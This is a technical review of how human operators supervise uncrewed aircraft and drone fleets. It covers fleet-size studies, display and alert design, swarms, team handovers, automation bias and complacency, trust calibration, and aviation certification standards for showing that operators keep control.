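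A study with the delivery company Wing found that fleet size had much less effect. Julie Adams of Oregon State University presented the results at a July 2025 meeting of a group that works on "m:N" operations, in which m operators share N aircraft. According to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), pilots were responsible for 10 to 24 "nests", the sites from which Wing's drones fly. Workload stayed low to moderate across that range, and neither it nor situation awareness changed much. Adams concluded that communication requirements affected workload and performance more than the number of aircraft did.

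When the Wing pilots faced two traffic conflicts at once, their measured workload was the lowest of any condition, but their situation awareness also fell. A low workload score is therefore poor evidence that an operator could handle simultaneous problems.

NASA's Langley Research Center has approached the question with its own control station software, MPATH. In *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station*, Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues describe early usability tests with six operators in simulation and seven supervising real drones. Participants rated the software highly, but each controlled only one aircraft.

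In later work at Langley, which Aerospace America reported in January 2026, the team flew five drones at the same time, each with its own supervisor, then ran simulations in which one person monitored several. Operators said they could not watch multiple aircraft at once and would need automation to handle the routine work. When they saw still pictures of a display for ten aircraft, they worried about the amount of information. The researchers concluded that "scaling from 4 to 10 vehicles would fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new interface.

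The evidence does not support an exact limit of four aircraft per operator. It comes from a comparison of four aircraft with ten that relied largely on operators' opinions and used still pictures for the larger fleet. A consultant who heard the presentation took it to mean that more than four aircraft would be problematic, and later coverage repeated this as NASA's finding. Michael Politowicz, one of the researchers, told the magazine that the number depends on what the operator has to do.

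### The Wisk simulation and company demonstrations

In July 2026 Wisk, a Boeing subsidiary developing an air taxi with no cockpit, announced the results of a simulation with NASA in which one supervisor managed three aircraft. Wisk (2026) says the simulation "substantiates the feasibility" of that ratio on real routes. The simulated aircraft flew between Moffett Federal Airfield and San Martin Airport in California, about 65 kilometres apart, in airspace run by air traffic control.

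The trials lasted four days. NASA provided the controllers, who used their existing tools and procedures, and Wisk provided the supervisors. Some scenarios included a missed approach followed by a landing elsewhere, and some gave a supervisor more than one emergency at a time. These scenarios make the simulation more relevant than one in which everything goes to plan.

Wisk and NASA measured response times, situation awareness and workload. Wisk's announcement reports that the trials succeeded, but it gives no scores and does not state how many supervisors took part. Wisk also declined to tell Brinkmann, who covered the trials for Aerospace America, how many flights were in the air at a time. Without these details, outsiders cannot tell how close the supervisors came to their limit or how long the second emergency had to wait.

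Other companies have reported larger or less specific results. The Israeli manufacturer Aeronautics says it has demonstrated control of several aircraft by one operator (Aviation Week, *Aeronautics Demos Single-User Multi-UAV Operations*, 2026). *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the American company MSBAI that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft, but that figure doesn't measure how many aircraft a person can supervise. A demonstration can show that the commands work. To show that the operator has control, a company would also need to report how often operators missed a problem and what happened when several problems arose at once.

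Military experience gives some reason for caution. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) notes that the Multi-Aircraft Capability, an earlier attempt to have each operator control more Predators, had limited success. In Cook and Smallman's view, the control stations of the time already had difficulty supporting one aircraft.

### Displays for a fleet

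The most direct way to add aircraft to a control station is to give each its own panel. The operator then has full detail on each aircraft and always knows where to find its fuel or altitude. But it is harder to see relationships between aircraft, such as two routes that cross or three landings due in the same minute. Cummings and Mitchell's table contained everything the timeline did, but operators had to cross-check the entries to find a clash. Panels that look alike also make it easier to send a command to the wrong aircraft.

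Management by alert lets the operator concentrate on the few aircraft that need help instead of watching every one. *HAT m:N Cognitive Task Analysis (CTA)* describes a NASA interface for supervising 100 small drones, with a central map, a list of aircraft and a list of events and alerts. Problems the designers did not create an alert for are harder to notice, and an operator who trusts the alerts may stop looking for them. For example, a slow drift in the navigation system may not cross an alert threshold until the aircraft is already in the wrong place.

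Alert order matters most during a shared event. If the storm produces seven alerts and the list puts the newest at the top, the aircraft with the least time left could be at the bottom. Sorting the alerts by how long each aircraft can safely wait would help the operator more. Xu and colleagues also recommend prioritizing combinations of faults, such as a low battery together with lost positioning.

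A third approach lets the operator command a group. In one version the operator calls a "play", as in team sports, which is a named procedure that the software adapts to the circumstances. An operator could select the four aircraft nearest a storm and call "hold clear of weather" once, instead of changing four routes. This shortens the interaction and can keep workload from growing with the size of the fleet. But the operator has less information about how the software divided the task and whether each aircraft is fit for its part. If one of the four has too little battery to hold, the software has to leave it out and tell the operator.

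Two of the FleetScape pilots suggested groups of this kind, for example one for each building. Xu and colleagues thought such groups would help, but warned that grouping drones is difficult without considering each one's condition.

FleetScape is a spatial display. The pilot wears a headset and sees a miniature three-dimensional model of the city showing the drones, their routes and the finished surfaces. Pilots could see a drone's height and its distance from a wall without combining a map with a camera picture. They used the model more than the flat map or the status list beside it.

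Pilots found individual drones harder to follow when the model became crowded. They had trouble selecting moving drones and went back to the status list to find them. Zooming in also hid drones outside the view. An early version automatically centred on the selected drone, rotated the model and followed the drone. This was quick, but pilots lost track of the rest of the mission, so the designers replaced it with a gentler zoom. In the experiment, as the fleet grew, pilots became better at naming the buildings where drones were working but worse at judging how much work was finished and which drones had stopped.

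### Swarms in the OFFSET trials

Fan-out assumes separate aircraft that need help one at a time. In a swarm, vehicles coordinate with one another and the operator directs them as a whole, so commanding a hundred vehicles may take the operator no longer than commanding ten. OFFSET, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested such swarms in field experiments with low-cost air and ground vehicles.

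*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes a system in which the operator draws on a touchscreen to show where the swarm should concentrate. Software sends this target to every vehicle. Each vehicle then keeps adjusting its path, using the method explained in *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), so that the swarm's time in each area matches the drawing. If the operator gives a pier twice the weight of a car park of the same size, the swarm should spend about twice as long at the pier. Vehicles that lose contact with the others can continue alone.

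The operator no longer has to manage each vehicle, but cannot tell from the drawing where each one will go. The operator gets feedback from plots of the swarm's progress, positions on a map and a view of the vehicles themselves. A swarm may need time to settle after a command, and an operator who mistakes the delay for a failure and sends another command could make matters worse.

The 2020 paper reports that the method worked in simulation and in field tests at OFFSET's third experiment. It leaves the effect on the operator's mental workload for later testing. The field trials therefore showed that the vehicles could follow commands of this kind, but not how well a person could supervise them while doing something else.

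Other OFFSET work shows that a "single operator" may depend on several other people. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team that took part in five large field experiments and settled on five roles. A swarm commander set the objectives and adjusted the plan but did not command the vehicles directly. A swarm operator worked with them and reported back. The other roles were swarm health engineer, field operations officer and field support staff. A vehicle-to-operator ratio that counted only the swarm operator would leave out most of the people who kept the swarm working.

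### Sharing aircraft among a team

Civil projects also expect operators to work in teams, so that an operator busy with a difficult aircraft can hand others over or call for help. Suppose a colleague is free when the storm blocks all seven delivery routes, and takes three of the aircraft. If the transfer took no time, the longest wait would fall from 120 seconds to 60. If each handover occupies both people for 10 seconds and they complete all three first, the longest wait is 90 seconds, so the handovers halve the time saved.

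Langley plans to hand over the "unhealthy" aircraft so that one person can concentrate on it while the other supervises the rest. This needs only one transfer, but the new operator has to understand the fault while the aircraft is already in trouble. Handing over the healthy aircraft instead leaves the fault with the person who already understands it, but needs more transfers. According to Aptima's summary, Langley also considers whether a task is quick or needs sustained attention. There is little reason to hand over an aircraft whose fault takes ten seconds to fix.

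NASA has studied teams in other settings too. In *Remote Pilot Handoffs in Large UAS Multi-Vehicle Operations*, Wolter and Davikoff took experts through tabletop scenarios involving large uncrewed aircraft to look for good handover practices and tools to support them. Such exercises can show what the receiving pilot needs to know, but not how long a tired pilot takes to absorb it. *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* examined whether automation could help several operators of small delivery drones manage their workload. Outside NASA's programme of expert exercises, *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) used a desktop simulation to study the burden of coordinating aircraft between operators, which the fan-out equation leaves out.

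A team also needs spare capacity for events that affect many aircraft at once. If the colleague has seven aircraft in the same storm, neither operator can help the other, and the last aircraft in each group still waits 120 seconds. An operating organisation could spread each operator's aircraft across regions, or keep an operator in reserve with no aircraft assigned. Both options cost money, and an operator with aircraft in several regions has to keep track of more weather and local procedures.

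The control station should also be able to call for help, because operators cannot ask for help with problems they have not noticed. Such missed problems caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. The station could add up the time needed for expected interventions, compare the total with how long each aircraft can wait, and alert a colleague when the operator would not reach them all in time. As in any handover, the colleague should have to accept the aircraft explicitly. If no one accepts in time, the aircraft should be able to carry out a safe action chosen before the flight, such as holding or landing, without human input.

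## Why attentive operators still miss automation errors

Even with a single aircraft to supervise and their eyes on the screen, operators can miss a mistake by the automation. There are four common ways for this to happen:

- Loss of situation awareness: the operator no longer grasps what is happening, what it means or what will happen next.
- Complacency: the operator checks the automation too little because it is usually right.
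- Automation bias: the operator accepts a wrong recommendation despite having information that contradicts it.
- Mode confusion: the operator thinks the automation is in one mode when it is in another, and so expects the wrong behaviour.

### Forty approvals on one flight

Suppose the coastguard aircraft spends four hours looking for a missing dinghy. Each time its software finds an object in the video, it labels the object and recommends either a closer look or continuing the search. The aircraft circles until the operator approves the recommendation.

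In the first hour, the operator compares each label with the picture and with reports from nearby ships, and the software is right every time. By the third hour, the operator approves each label after a glance and uses the time saved to answer the radio. This complacency does no harm as long as the software is right.

The aircraft has also been navigating by itself. Planning each leg would have made the operator think about the tide and realise that a drifting dinghy should by now be near the eastern edge of the search area. An operator who has only watched the route can read every number on the screen without realising this, and has lost situation awareness.

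Near the eastern edge of the search area, the software labels an orange shape as a fishing buoy and recommends carrying on. The search coordinator has already radioed that the dinghy is orange. The operator looks at the blurred picture and remembers the message, but shows automation bias by deciding that the software can probably tell a buoy from a boat and approving its recommendation.

A few minutes later the operator has second thoughts and sends the aircraft back, expecting it to take a look and then resume the search. But the command puts the aircraft into a holding mode, in which it circles until someone gives it a new route. The operator turns to another task, and the search is delayed by half an hour because of mode confusion.

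The flight log lists forty recommendations and forty approvals. It does not show that the operator checked the recommendations carefully in the first hour but later approved them as a formality.

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, treat automation bias as one form of complacent behaviour, and note that people who accept a bad recommendation may have recognised that they did not know enough to overrule it. Glancing at a recommendation instead of checking it fully can also be a sensible use of time. If the software is wrong once in 200 recommendations and a proper check takes 30 seconds, the operator spends 100 minutes on checks for each error caught. That is clearly worthwhile if the error would leave someone in the sea, but not if it would only mean a detour to look at a buoy.

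Mode confusion is a known problem in airliners. Slides by the consultancy SA Technologies list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg as a possible case. The same knob set either the descent rate or the descent angle, depending on the mode, much as the lever at Nogales did different things on different consoles. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at 150 knots would be only about 880 feet per minute.

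### Watching without understanding

The psychologist Mica Endsley divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving what is there, understanding it, and projecting what will happen next. In 1995, Endsley and Esin Kiris studied how automation affects this awareness, using a navigation task in which an expert system (software that applies a specialist's rules) made some or all of the decisions. When the system failed, poor awareness was associated with slower decisions. People who have only been monitoring a task are poorly prepared to take it over, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

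In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues summarise the result as more problems with partial automation than with manual work, and the most with full automation. According to Wright and colleagues, an intermediate level of automation improved people's perception of the situation but not their understanding of it. These results come from a laboratory navigation task, which differs greatly from a coastguard flight, so they indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

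Agbeyibor and colleagues ran a more closely related experiment at Georgia Tech. They put 28 people aged 19 to 35 in a simulated aircraft cabin with an automated pilot. The participants had to classify ships along a coast while the aircraft kept out of range of the armed ones. In one version, the aircraft flew a fixed search pattern and the participant had to reroute it around danger. In the other, software avoided the danger by itself, changing the planned controls only as much as needed to keep the aircraft out of every danger zone.

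Automatic avoidance reduced damage to the aircraft and made the results more consistent when there were many ships, but with few ships there was almost no damage even when participants did the rerouting. With many ships, on a scale from 0 to 1 combining damage and mission time, the scores of the middle half of participants spanned 0.057 with automatic avoidance and 0.163 without it.

Sometimes, however, the software could find no way to avoid the danger zones. It gave no warning when this happened, and the aircraft flew on and took damage unless the participant stepped in. Eye trackers showed that participants looked at the control station just as much with automatic avoidance as without it, so it is hard to blame the missed failures on people looking away.

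Agbeyibor and colleagues also asked participants a question about the situation after each trial. With many ships, 70.3% passed after flying the fixed pattern and 44.4% after automatic avoidance. This gap may reflect a difference in the questions rather than a loss of awareness. After the fixed pattern, participants estimated how many red targets had appeared. After automatic avoidance, they picked the part of the search area with the fewest ships, which may be harder. The missed failures are more convincing evidence of lost awareness, although they happened by accident and did not affect every participant.

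These participants sat aboard the simulated aircraft and flew short missions. A remote operator also has to cope with link delay and may be several hours into a shift. Findings about fatigue from watching a single display may not apply directly either. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, points out that operators of several aircraft switch between tasks with help from automation, unlike people in standard experiments on sustained attention.

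### What awareness and workload scores measure

The most direct way to measure an operator's awareness is to freeze a simulation, hide the display and ask questions with known answers. This method is called the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), and the FleetScape study used much the same approach with its drone pilots. Freezing the simulation interrupts the task, so many researchers give operators a questionnaire afterwards instead.

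In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own experience on ten items. Three concern the demands of the situation (D), four the attention they could supply (S), and three their understanding (U). The score adds up the ratings in each group:

SA = U + S − D

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed.

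A recent experiment on vibrating alerts used both questionnaires. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 students and research staff at Cranfield University to monitor a simulated car and a simulated drone. Up to three other vehicles then converged on the monitored vehicle. Participants saw the approaching vehicles on screens, felt their directions through a vest with 40 vibrating motors, or did both.

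| Vehicle and alert | Awareness (SART) | Demand | Understanding | Workload (NASA-TLX) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, screens | 21.3 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Car, vest | 23.7 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 4.6 |
| Car, both | 25.5 | 3.7 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Drone, screens | 16.0 | 5.8 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Drone, vest | 21.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| Drone, both | 21.5 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.8 |

(The paper's text gives 23.69 for the car with both alerts, but the average ratings support the higher figure.)

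The scores do not fully support Wang and colleagues' conclusions that the vest improved awareness without adding workload and that vibration alone is enough for hazard awareness. With the drone, the vest alone scored 5.5 points higher than the screens alone, but about 3.3 of those points came from lower ratings for demand and only about 2 from higher ratings for understanding. With the screens off, participants had less to look at, so the task may have felt easier whether or not they knew where the drones were. Across both vehicles, only the combination of vest and screens significantly improved understanding compared with screens alone.

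Participants also reported the number, positions and order of the approaching vehicles, but Wang and colleagues do not say how often these reports were correct or how long they took. Workload did not differ significantly between the types of alert, but the study had less than a 40% chance of detecting a difference of the observed size. The lower awareness with the drone is also hard to interpret, because the drone had 14 possible hazard positions at three heights and the car had eight, all at one height.

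A sound signaled the hazard in every trial, and participants had unlimited time to answer. The experiment therefore did not test whether a vest would help someone notice an unexpected fault after two uneventful hours.

SART has a more general weakness. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) describe an experiment in which SAGAT detected an improvement and SART did not. They suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. A complacent operator could be very confident about a situation they had misread.

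### False alarms and missed faults

Designers of a monitoring aid can partly choose which mistakes it makes. If software on the coastguard aircraft raises an alarm at the slightest engine vibration, it will catch nearly every fault but give many false alarms. Setting a higher threshold for the alarm will reduce false alarms but cause the software to miss more faults.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, studied how operators react to each kind of automation error. In two simulator experiments, 32 and 24 participants, including some licensed pilots, flew an uncrewed aircraft while searching for targets and watching for system failures. Dixon and Wickens distinguished compliance, responding when the alarm sounds, from reliance, assuming all is well while it is silent.

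When aids were unreliable, their false alarms were associated with poorer performance on system failures, because false alarms make people less willing to respond. Faults the aids missed were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks, because people keep checking the instruments themselves, which takes attention away from the search. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects are largely independent.

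In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues used eye movements to study the same problem. They compared no aid, an aid that was always right, and two aids that were right 60% of the time, one prone to false alarms and the other to misses. An alarm on an approved aircraft should be right much more often than that, so operators would have less reason to distrust it and complacency would become the greater concern.

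### Judging trust by what operators accept

Asking operators how much they trust the automation does not establish whether they trust it the right amount. Their decisions are better evidence. Each recommendation is either right or wrong, and the operator either accepts or rejects it:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation is right | Correct acceptance | Unnecessary rejection |
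| Recommendation is wrong | Wrong acceptance | Correct rejection |

Trust is well calibrated when operators accept most of the right recommendations and reject most of the wrong ones. Researchers need to report both rates, because overall accuracy can be misleading. If the software is right 99% of the time, an operator who approves everything is also right 99% of the time but never catches an error.

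Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, measured both rates in a simulation where people directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. For each mission, an automated planner offered a preferred plan and an alternative. The preferred plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Each participant used three versions of the display: one showed only the basic plan, one added the planner's reasons, and one added both its reasons and its uncertainty.

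Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, gives the rates for the two fuller displays and the gains at each step. The remaining figures in this table follow by arithmetic:

| What the planner showed | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | All decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
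| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

Participants with the basic display were right only slightly more often than the 62.5% they would have scored by accepting every plan. Displaying reasons improved both rates. Displaying uncertainty mainly helped participants reject wrong plans, though they still accepted about one in five of them. Neither workload nor response time increased.

These are large gains, but people have good reason to check a planner that is wrong three times in eight. The coastguard operator's software is wrong once in 200 recommendations, so the operator has much less reason to read the explanation.

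Reliability and transparency may also affect trust differently. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes an experiment by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Participants relied on the swarm more when their trust was based mainly on its reliability, whereas trust based on transparency increased correct rejections.

### Showing reasons and uncertainty

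Showing operators the automation's reasoning has the most evidence of the proposed remedies, but the results are mixed. In experiments by Wright and colleagues, participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles, one of them an uncrewed aircraft, while software suggested route changes, about a third of which were wrong. Some participants saw only the suggestion, some also saw a brief reason such as dense fog, and others saw both the reason and the time of the report it was based on.

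Participants who saw only the reason accepted fewer wrong suggestions than either of the other groups. Showing the time as well removed this benefit, apparently because participants were unsure how to interpret it. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route, and the reasons then had little effect on complacency; differences between individuals mattered more.

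In one experiment that Bhaskara reviewed, displaying predicted outcomes improved awareness, but the improvement was no longer clear once the display also showed uncertainty. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments and found a generally favourable trend. Most found no added workload, but two found an increase, and one found slower responses to proposed plans. Twelve of the 17 tested people without relevant expertise, typically students or members of the public. The other five tested nuclear plant operators, airline pilots and car drivers, so the review offers little direct evidence about professional operators of uncrewed aircraft.

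The reasons software gives can also be wrong. Bhaskara notes that the supporting information in Mercado and colleagues' experiment was always accurate. Software that mistakes a dinghy for a buoy might report that the shape and colour match a buoy, which could make the operator more likely to agree. The operator needs some evidence from outside that software, such as the coordinator's description of the dinghy.

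### Requiring a check before approval

A control station could block an approval until the operator has checked something. Neither Mercado and colleagues nor Wright and colleagues tested this. Their results support it only indirectly, by showing that people make better decisions when they consider relevant evidence.

Agbeyibor and colleagues point to cars that require regular input on the steering wheel or monitor the driver's gaze. These checks can show that someone is present and looking, but not that the person understands the situation. In the Georgia Tech simulator, people who spent more time looking at the control station did not have better awareness.

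A better check would make the operator judge the object from independent information, without relying on the software's answer. The software could prompt the operator to consider whether the object might be the dinghy before showing its own label, then highlight any disagreement.

Forty such checks at 20 seconds each would take more than 13 minutes of the flight. By lengthening every interaction, they would also reduce the number of aircraft one person could supervise, and they could use up the time available for an urgent veto. Like routine confirmations, these checks are best kept for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as abandoning part of a search area.

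### Adapting the automation to workload

Adaptive automation takes on more work when the operator is busy and gives it back when the workload drops. Bhaskara describes a model by Joseph Lyons in which a machine detects that its operator is tired or distressed, alerts them, and either recommends more automation or takes control. Agbeyibor and colleagues have proposed, but not tested, an automated pilot that would use sensors on the operator's body to adjust the aircraft's speed and flying style.

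In their existing results, automatic avoidance was most useful when there were many ships, which was also when participants' awareness appeared to suffer. Adding automation at the busiest moment may prevent immediate damage but leave the operator less able to deal with a failure. When the operator takes the task back, they have to catch up on what happened in the meantime.

Automation that changes its own role can cause mode confusion, because the operator may not know whether they or the automation is responsible for a task. Sensors that monitor the operator's workload could register excitement as overload. The station could require the operator's approval before taking over a task, which would protect the operator's authority but add a decision when the operator may already be overloaded.

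A simpler option is to fix automation at an intermediate level that leaves some decisions to the operator. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored this as a way to keep people involved. A fixed level avoids unexpected changes of role, but the operator has to do more work even when busy.

### Training with deliberate faults

Trainers can let operators experience automation errors in a simulator before they encounter them in flight. Some participants in the Georgia Tech experiment did so by accident. After the avoidance software failed, they said they trusted it less and would rely on it in open areas but not close to enemy ships. The distinction is sensible, but the researchers did not test whether it led to better decisions on later flights.

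The closest evidence on planned training concerns explaining a robot's limits rather than training people with faults. *Supporting Artificial Social Intelligence With Theory of Mind* describes an experiment by Talone in which some participants were taught which materials in the environment made it harder for a robot to detect objects. They were more likely to rely on the robot appropriately, agreeing with it where those materials were absent. For the coastguard operator, the equivalent would be learning that the software often confuses small orange boats with buoys in rough water.

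Fault training takes simulator and instructor time, and it can make operators too distrustful of the software. If the software is wrong in every third exercise but only once in 200 recommendations on real flights, operators may start by rejecting good advice, then relax after months without an error. Trainers could detect both problems by measuring how often operators correctly accept and correctly reject recommendations, both after the course and some months later. They would need to vary the faults and not announce them, because an operator who has practised only engine failures may be no better at spotting a plausible but wrong label.

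## How manufacturers show that operators can keep control

A manufacturer of delivery aircraft might tell a regulator that a trained operator can stop an unintended route change before the aircraft leaves its approved area. To support that claim, the manufacturer needs evidence about the aircraft, the link, the control station and the people who use it. An assurance case organises this evidence into an argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

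### Making the claim testable

No one can test the claim until it includes numbers. In this invented example, one operator supervises one small aircraft carrying medicine. The route stays at least 600 metres from the edge of the approved area, and the aircraft's ground speed is 20 metres per second. If it turned straight towards the edge, it would take at least 30 seconds to get there.

The control station takes 2 seconds to receive and display the change. A hold command takes 1 second to reach the aircraft, which then needs 4 seconds to stop. That leaves 23 seconds for the operator to notice the change, understand it and send the command. The manufacturer allows 20 seconds and keeps 3 in reserve.

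These figures depend on the wind. With a strong tailwind, the same aircraft might cover 30 metres per second. It would reach the edge in 20 seconds and need 6 seconds to stop, and the operator would have only 11 seconds to respond. An operator who always takes 15 seconds would stop the aircraft in time on a calm day but not in this wind. The manufacturer therefore limits the claim to ground speeds of up to 20 metres per second, and must ensure that the aircraft stays within that limit.

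Terms such as "trained" and "unintended" also need definitions. "Trained" could mean that the operator has passed a particular course within the past year. "Unintended" could cover any change that the operator did not order and no approved procedure required, whether it came from a software fault, a corrupted message or an accidental input by the operator.

### Hazards, tasks and assumed responses

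Engineers start with a functional hazard assessment, listing what each function does, how it could fail and how serious the result would be. For the function "follow the approved route", the aircraft might leave the route with the operator's knowledge, leave it without the operator's knowledge, or ignore a command to hold. The usual guide to this work in civil aviation is *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), published by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle and aerospace industries.

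Neogi, Graydon and colleagues explain in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that ARP4761A requires analysts to describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. The safety analysis therefore assumes that the operator will command a hold within 20 seconds. If that assumption is wrong, the analysis underestimates the danger even if every calculation about the equipment is correct.

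After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, aviation authorities asked SAE's safety and human factors committees to improve the treatment of such assumptions. Aircraft makers have their own internal methods, but Neogi and colleagues found no well-established industry document on how to validate them. Several organisations are trying to fill the gap:

- EASA has proposed a structured method for large aircraft, FlightGlobal reports, which includes how crews recognise and diagnose a failure.
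- GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024), from an association of aircraft manufacturers, describes the general parts of an error analysis without prescribing a method.
- EUROCAE's *WG-63 SG-2* lists a report on human considerations in functional hazard assessments as a draft with a target date of June 2026. EUROCAE is a European standards body for aviation equipment.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands rather than failures, because a hazard assessment that starts from failures can miss accidents in which nothing breaks. Analysts consider what would happen if someone gave a command at the wrong time, failed to give it, or stopped it too soon. For example, an operator might hold the aircraft correctly but then release it with the wrong route still loaded, so that it heads for the edge again. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis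 (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023) covers the use of STPA for human-machine interaction.

A task analysis then divides the operator's 20 seconds into steps. For each step, the manufacturer works out what could go wrong and what the control station must provide:

| Operator's step | Time allowed | Foreseeable error | Interface requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
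| Notices the alert | 5 s | Takes it for a minor fault | A distinct sound for an unapproved route change |
| Recognises the new route | 6 s | Assumes a colleague ordered it | Old and new routes on one map, with the source of the change |
| Decides to hold | 5 s | Waits for the aircraft to correct itself | Time left before the edge |
| Sends the command | 4 s | Opens the wrong menu | A dedicated hold button, always visible |

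### What the engineering standards establish

Requirements like these enter a development process described in SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). Engineers validate the requirements by showing that they are the right ones, for example that 20 seconds is long enough for real operators. They verify the design by showing that it meets the requirements, for example by measuring whether the alert appears within 2 seconds.

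The safety assessment in ARP4761A determines how serious each failure would be, and the development process in ARP4754B applies more rigour to functions whose failure would do more harm. Neogi and colleagues note that aviation authorities recognise both documents as a way to comply with the rules on equipment failure in large aeroplanes, but they are still recommended practices. In June 2026 SAE International added the *AIR4757 ARP4754B Clarification Notice*, which also contains recommendations rather than regulatory requirements.

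RTCA's DO-178C, published in 2011, covers the software. It has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Developers must trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. They also measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At level A, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Together, the tracing and testing provide strong evidence that the software does what its requirements specify and contains little unexplained code.

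Tests showing that software meets its requirements are not evidence that the requirements suit the people who use it. For example, a requirement might be to sound an alert when the aircraft strays more than 50 metres from its active route, and the software might pass every test. If a corrupted message then replaces the active route with another one, the aircraft follows the new route exactly and the alert never sounds. The software meets its requirement, but it should have been required to compare the aircraft's position with the approved route.

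Meeting a correct requirement may still not help the operator. The alert could sound on time, but the operator could mistake it for one of the twenty harmless messages that arrived that morning. A code review would not reveal this problem, because it comes from what the operator has learned to expect. At Nogales, the second console closed the fuel valve as designed, but the pilot did not realise what had happened.

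### A blank display and a false one

An operator whose map goes blank knows immediately that something is wrong and can order a hold. But if the map shows the aircraft on its approved route when it is actually flying towards the edge of its operating area, the operator has no reason to act. A safety analysis therefore cannot rely on the operator to catch this second failure.

Stale data can make the operator's map wrong, as can a navigation fault that makes the aircraft report the wrong position. The operator needs an independent source, such as a ground receiver that locates the aircraft from its radio signal, because a second screen would use the same report as the first.

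Safety engineers treat losing information and displaying false information as separate failures, and often set a stricter limit on false information. They can also make a false display obvious by having the control station compare two independent position sources, then remove the aircraft symbol and sound an alert when the sources disagree. The operator will lose the symbol more often, sometimes because only the less important source has failed, but will be less likely to trust a symbol in the wrong position.

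Trials in which the map is always accurate show how well operators respond to an accurate map, but they do not support relying on the operator when the map is wrong.

### Designing for foreseeable error

The certification rules for large crewed aeroplanes address usability in section 25.1302, which has almost the same text in the United States and Europe. Controls and information must suit the crew's tasks. Equipment must behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way and let the crew intervene as the task requires. As far as practicable, designers must also enable a trained crew to manage the errors people can reasonably be expected to make with the equipment.

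The rule treats such errors as a normal part of using equipment. It excludes malicious or reckless acts and errors of skill in manual flying. Designers can manage an error by making it harmless, less likely, or easier to notice or reverse. If the operator releases a hold too early, the station could show that the unapproved route is still loaded and require the operator to choose a route before the aircraft moves.

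Applying the rule takes judgement. According to EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, findings about human abilities and limits are open to wide interpretation and vary with how new, complex and integrated a design is. Its guidance describes a structured way to choose methods of showing compliance. Interpretations of the rule still diverged despite the common text, a problem taken up by CATA (2018), a group of authorities that certify large transport aircraft.

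The approach is no longer limited to large aeroplanes. AIN's *EASA Intros Human Factors to Rotorcraft Cockpit Design* (2021) reports that EASA added human factors assessments to its specifications for small and large helicopters. The basic method should also work for a control station, since a manufacturer can list the operator's tasks, predict errors and test whether people recover from them.

The rule's assumptions apply less well to remote operation. Neogi and colleagues point out that it implicitly treats the aircraft as a tool of the pilots who are responsible for it. A remote operator may supervise several aircraft that change their own routes, and may discover an error only after the link delay. Reversing the error takes another message, which might not arrive. An error that is easy to recover from in a cockpit could therefore be serious at a control station. The manufacturer has to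 repeat the evaluation with the link delay, fleet size and training that its operators will have.

### Planning the human factors evaluation

A human factors evaluation plan sets out who will take part, what they will do and what will count as a failure. Writing it before the trials prevents the manufacturer from later choosing a measure that favours its product. For the delivery aircraft, a trial could count as a success only if the operator sends the hold command within 20 seconds and does not release the aircraft onto the wrong route. The participants should resemble the people who will do the job, so the engineers who designed the display should not take part.

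*UAS GCS Human Systems Integration (HSI) Guidance* (Stewart, 2014) describes the equivalent work for a Canadian military purchase. Stewart sorted the certification requirements for a control station by whether they needed human factors review. The supporting plans separately covered operator tasks, information flow, training needs and interface requirements. Stewart argued that such a programme matters even more when a buyer chooses a finished product, because the buyer has less influence over its design and must fit staffing and training around it.

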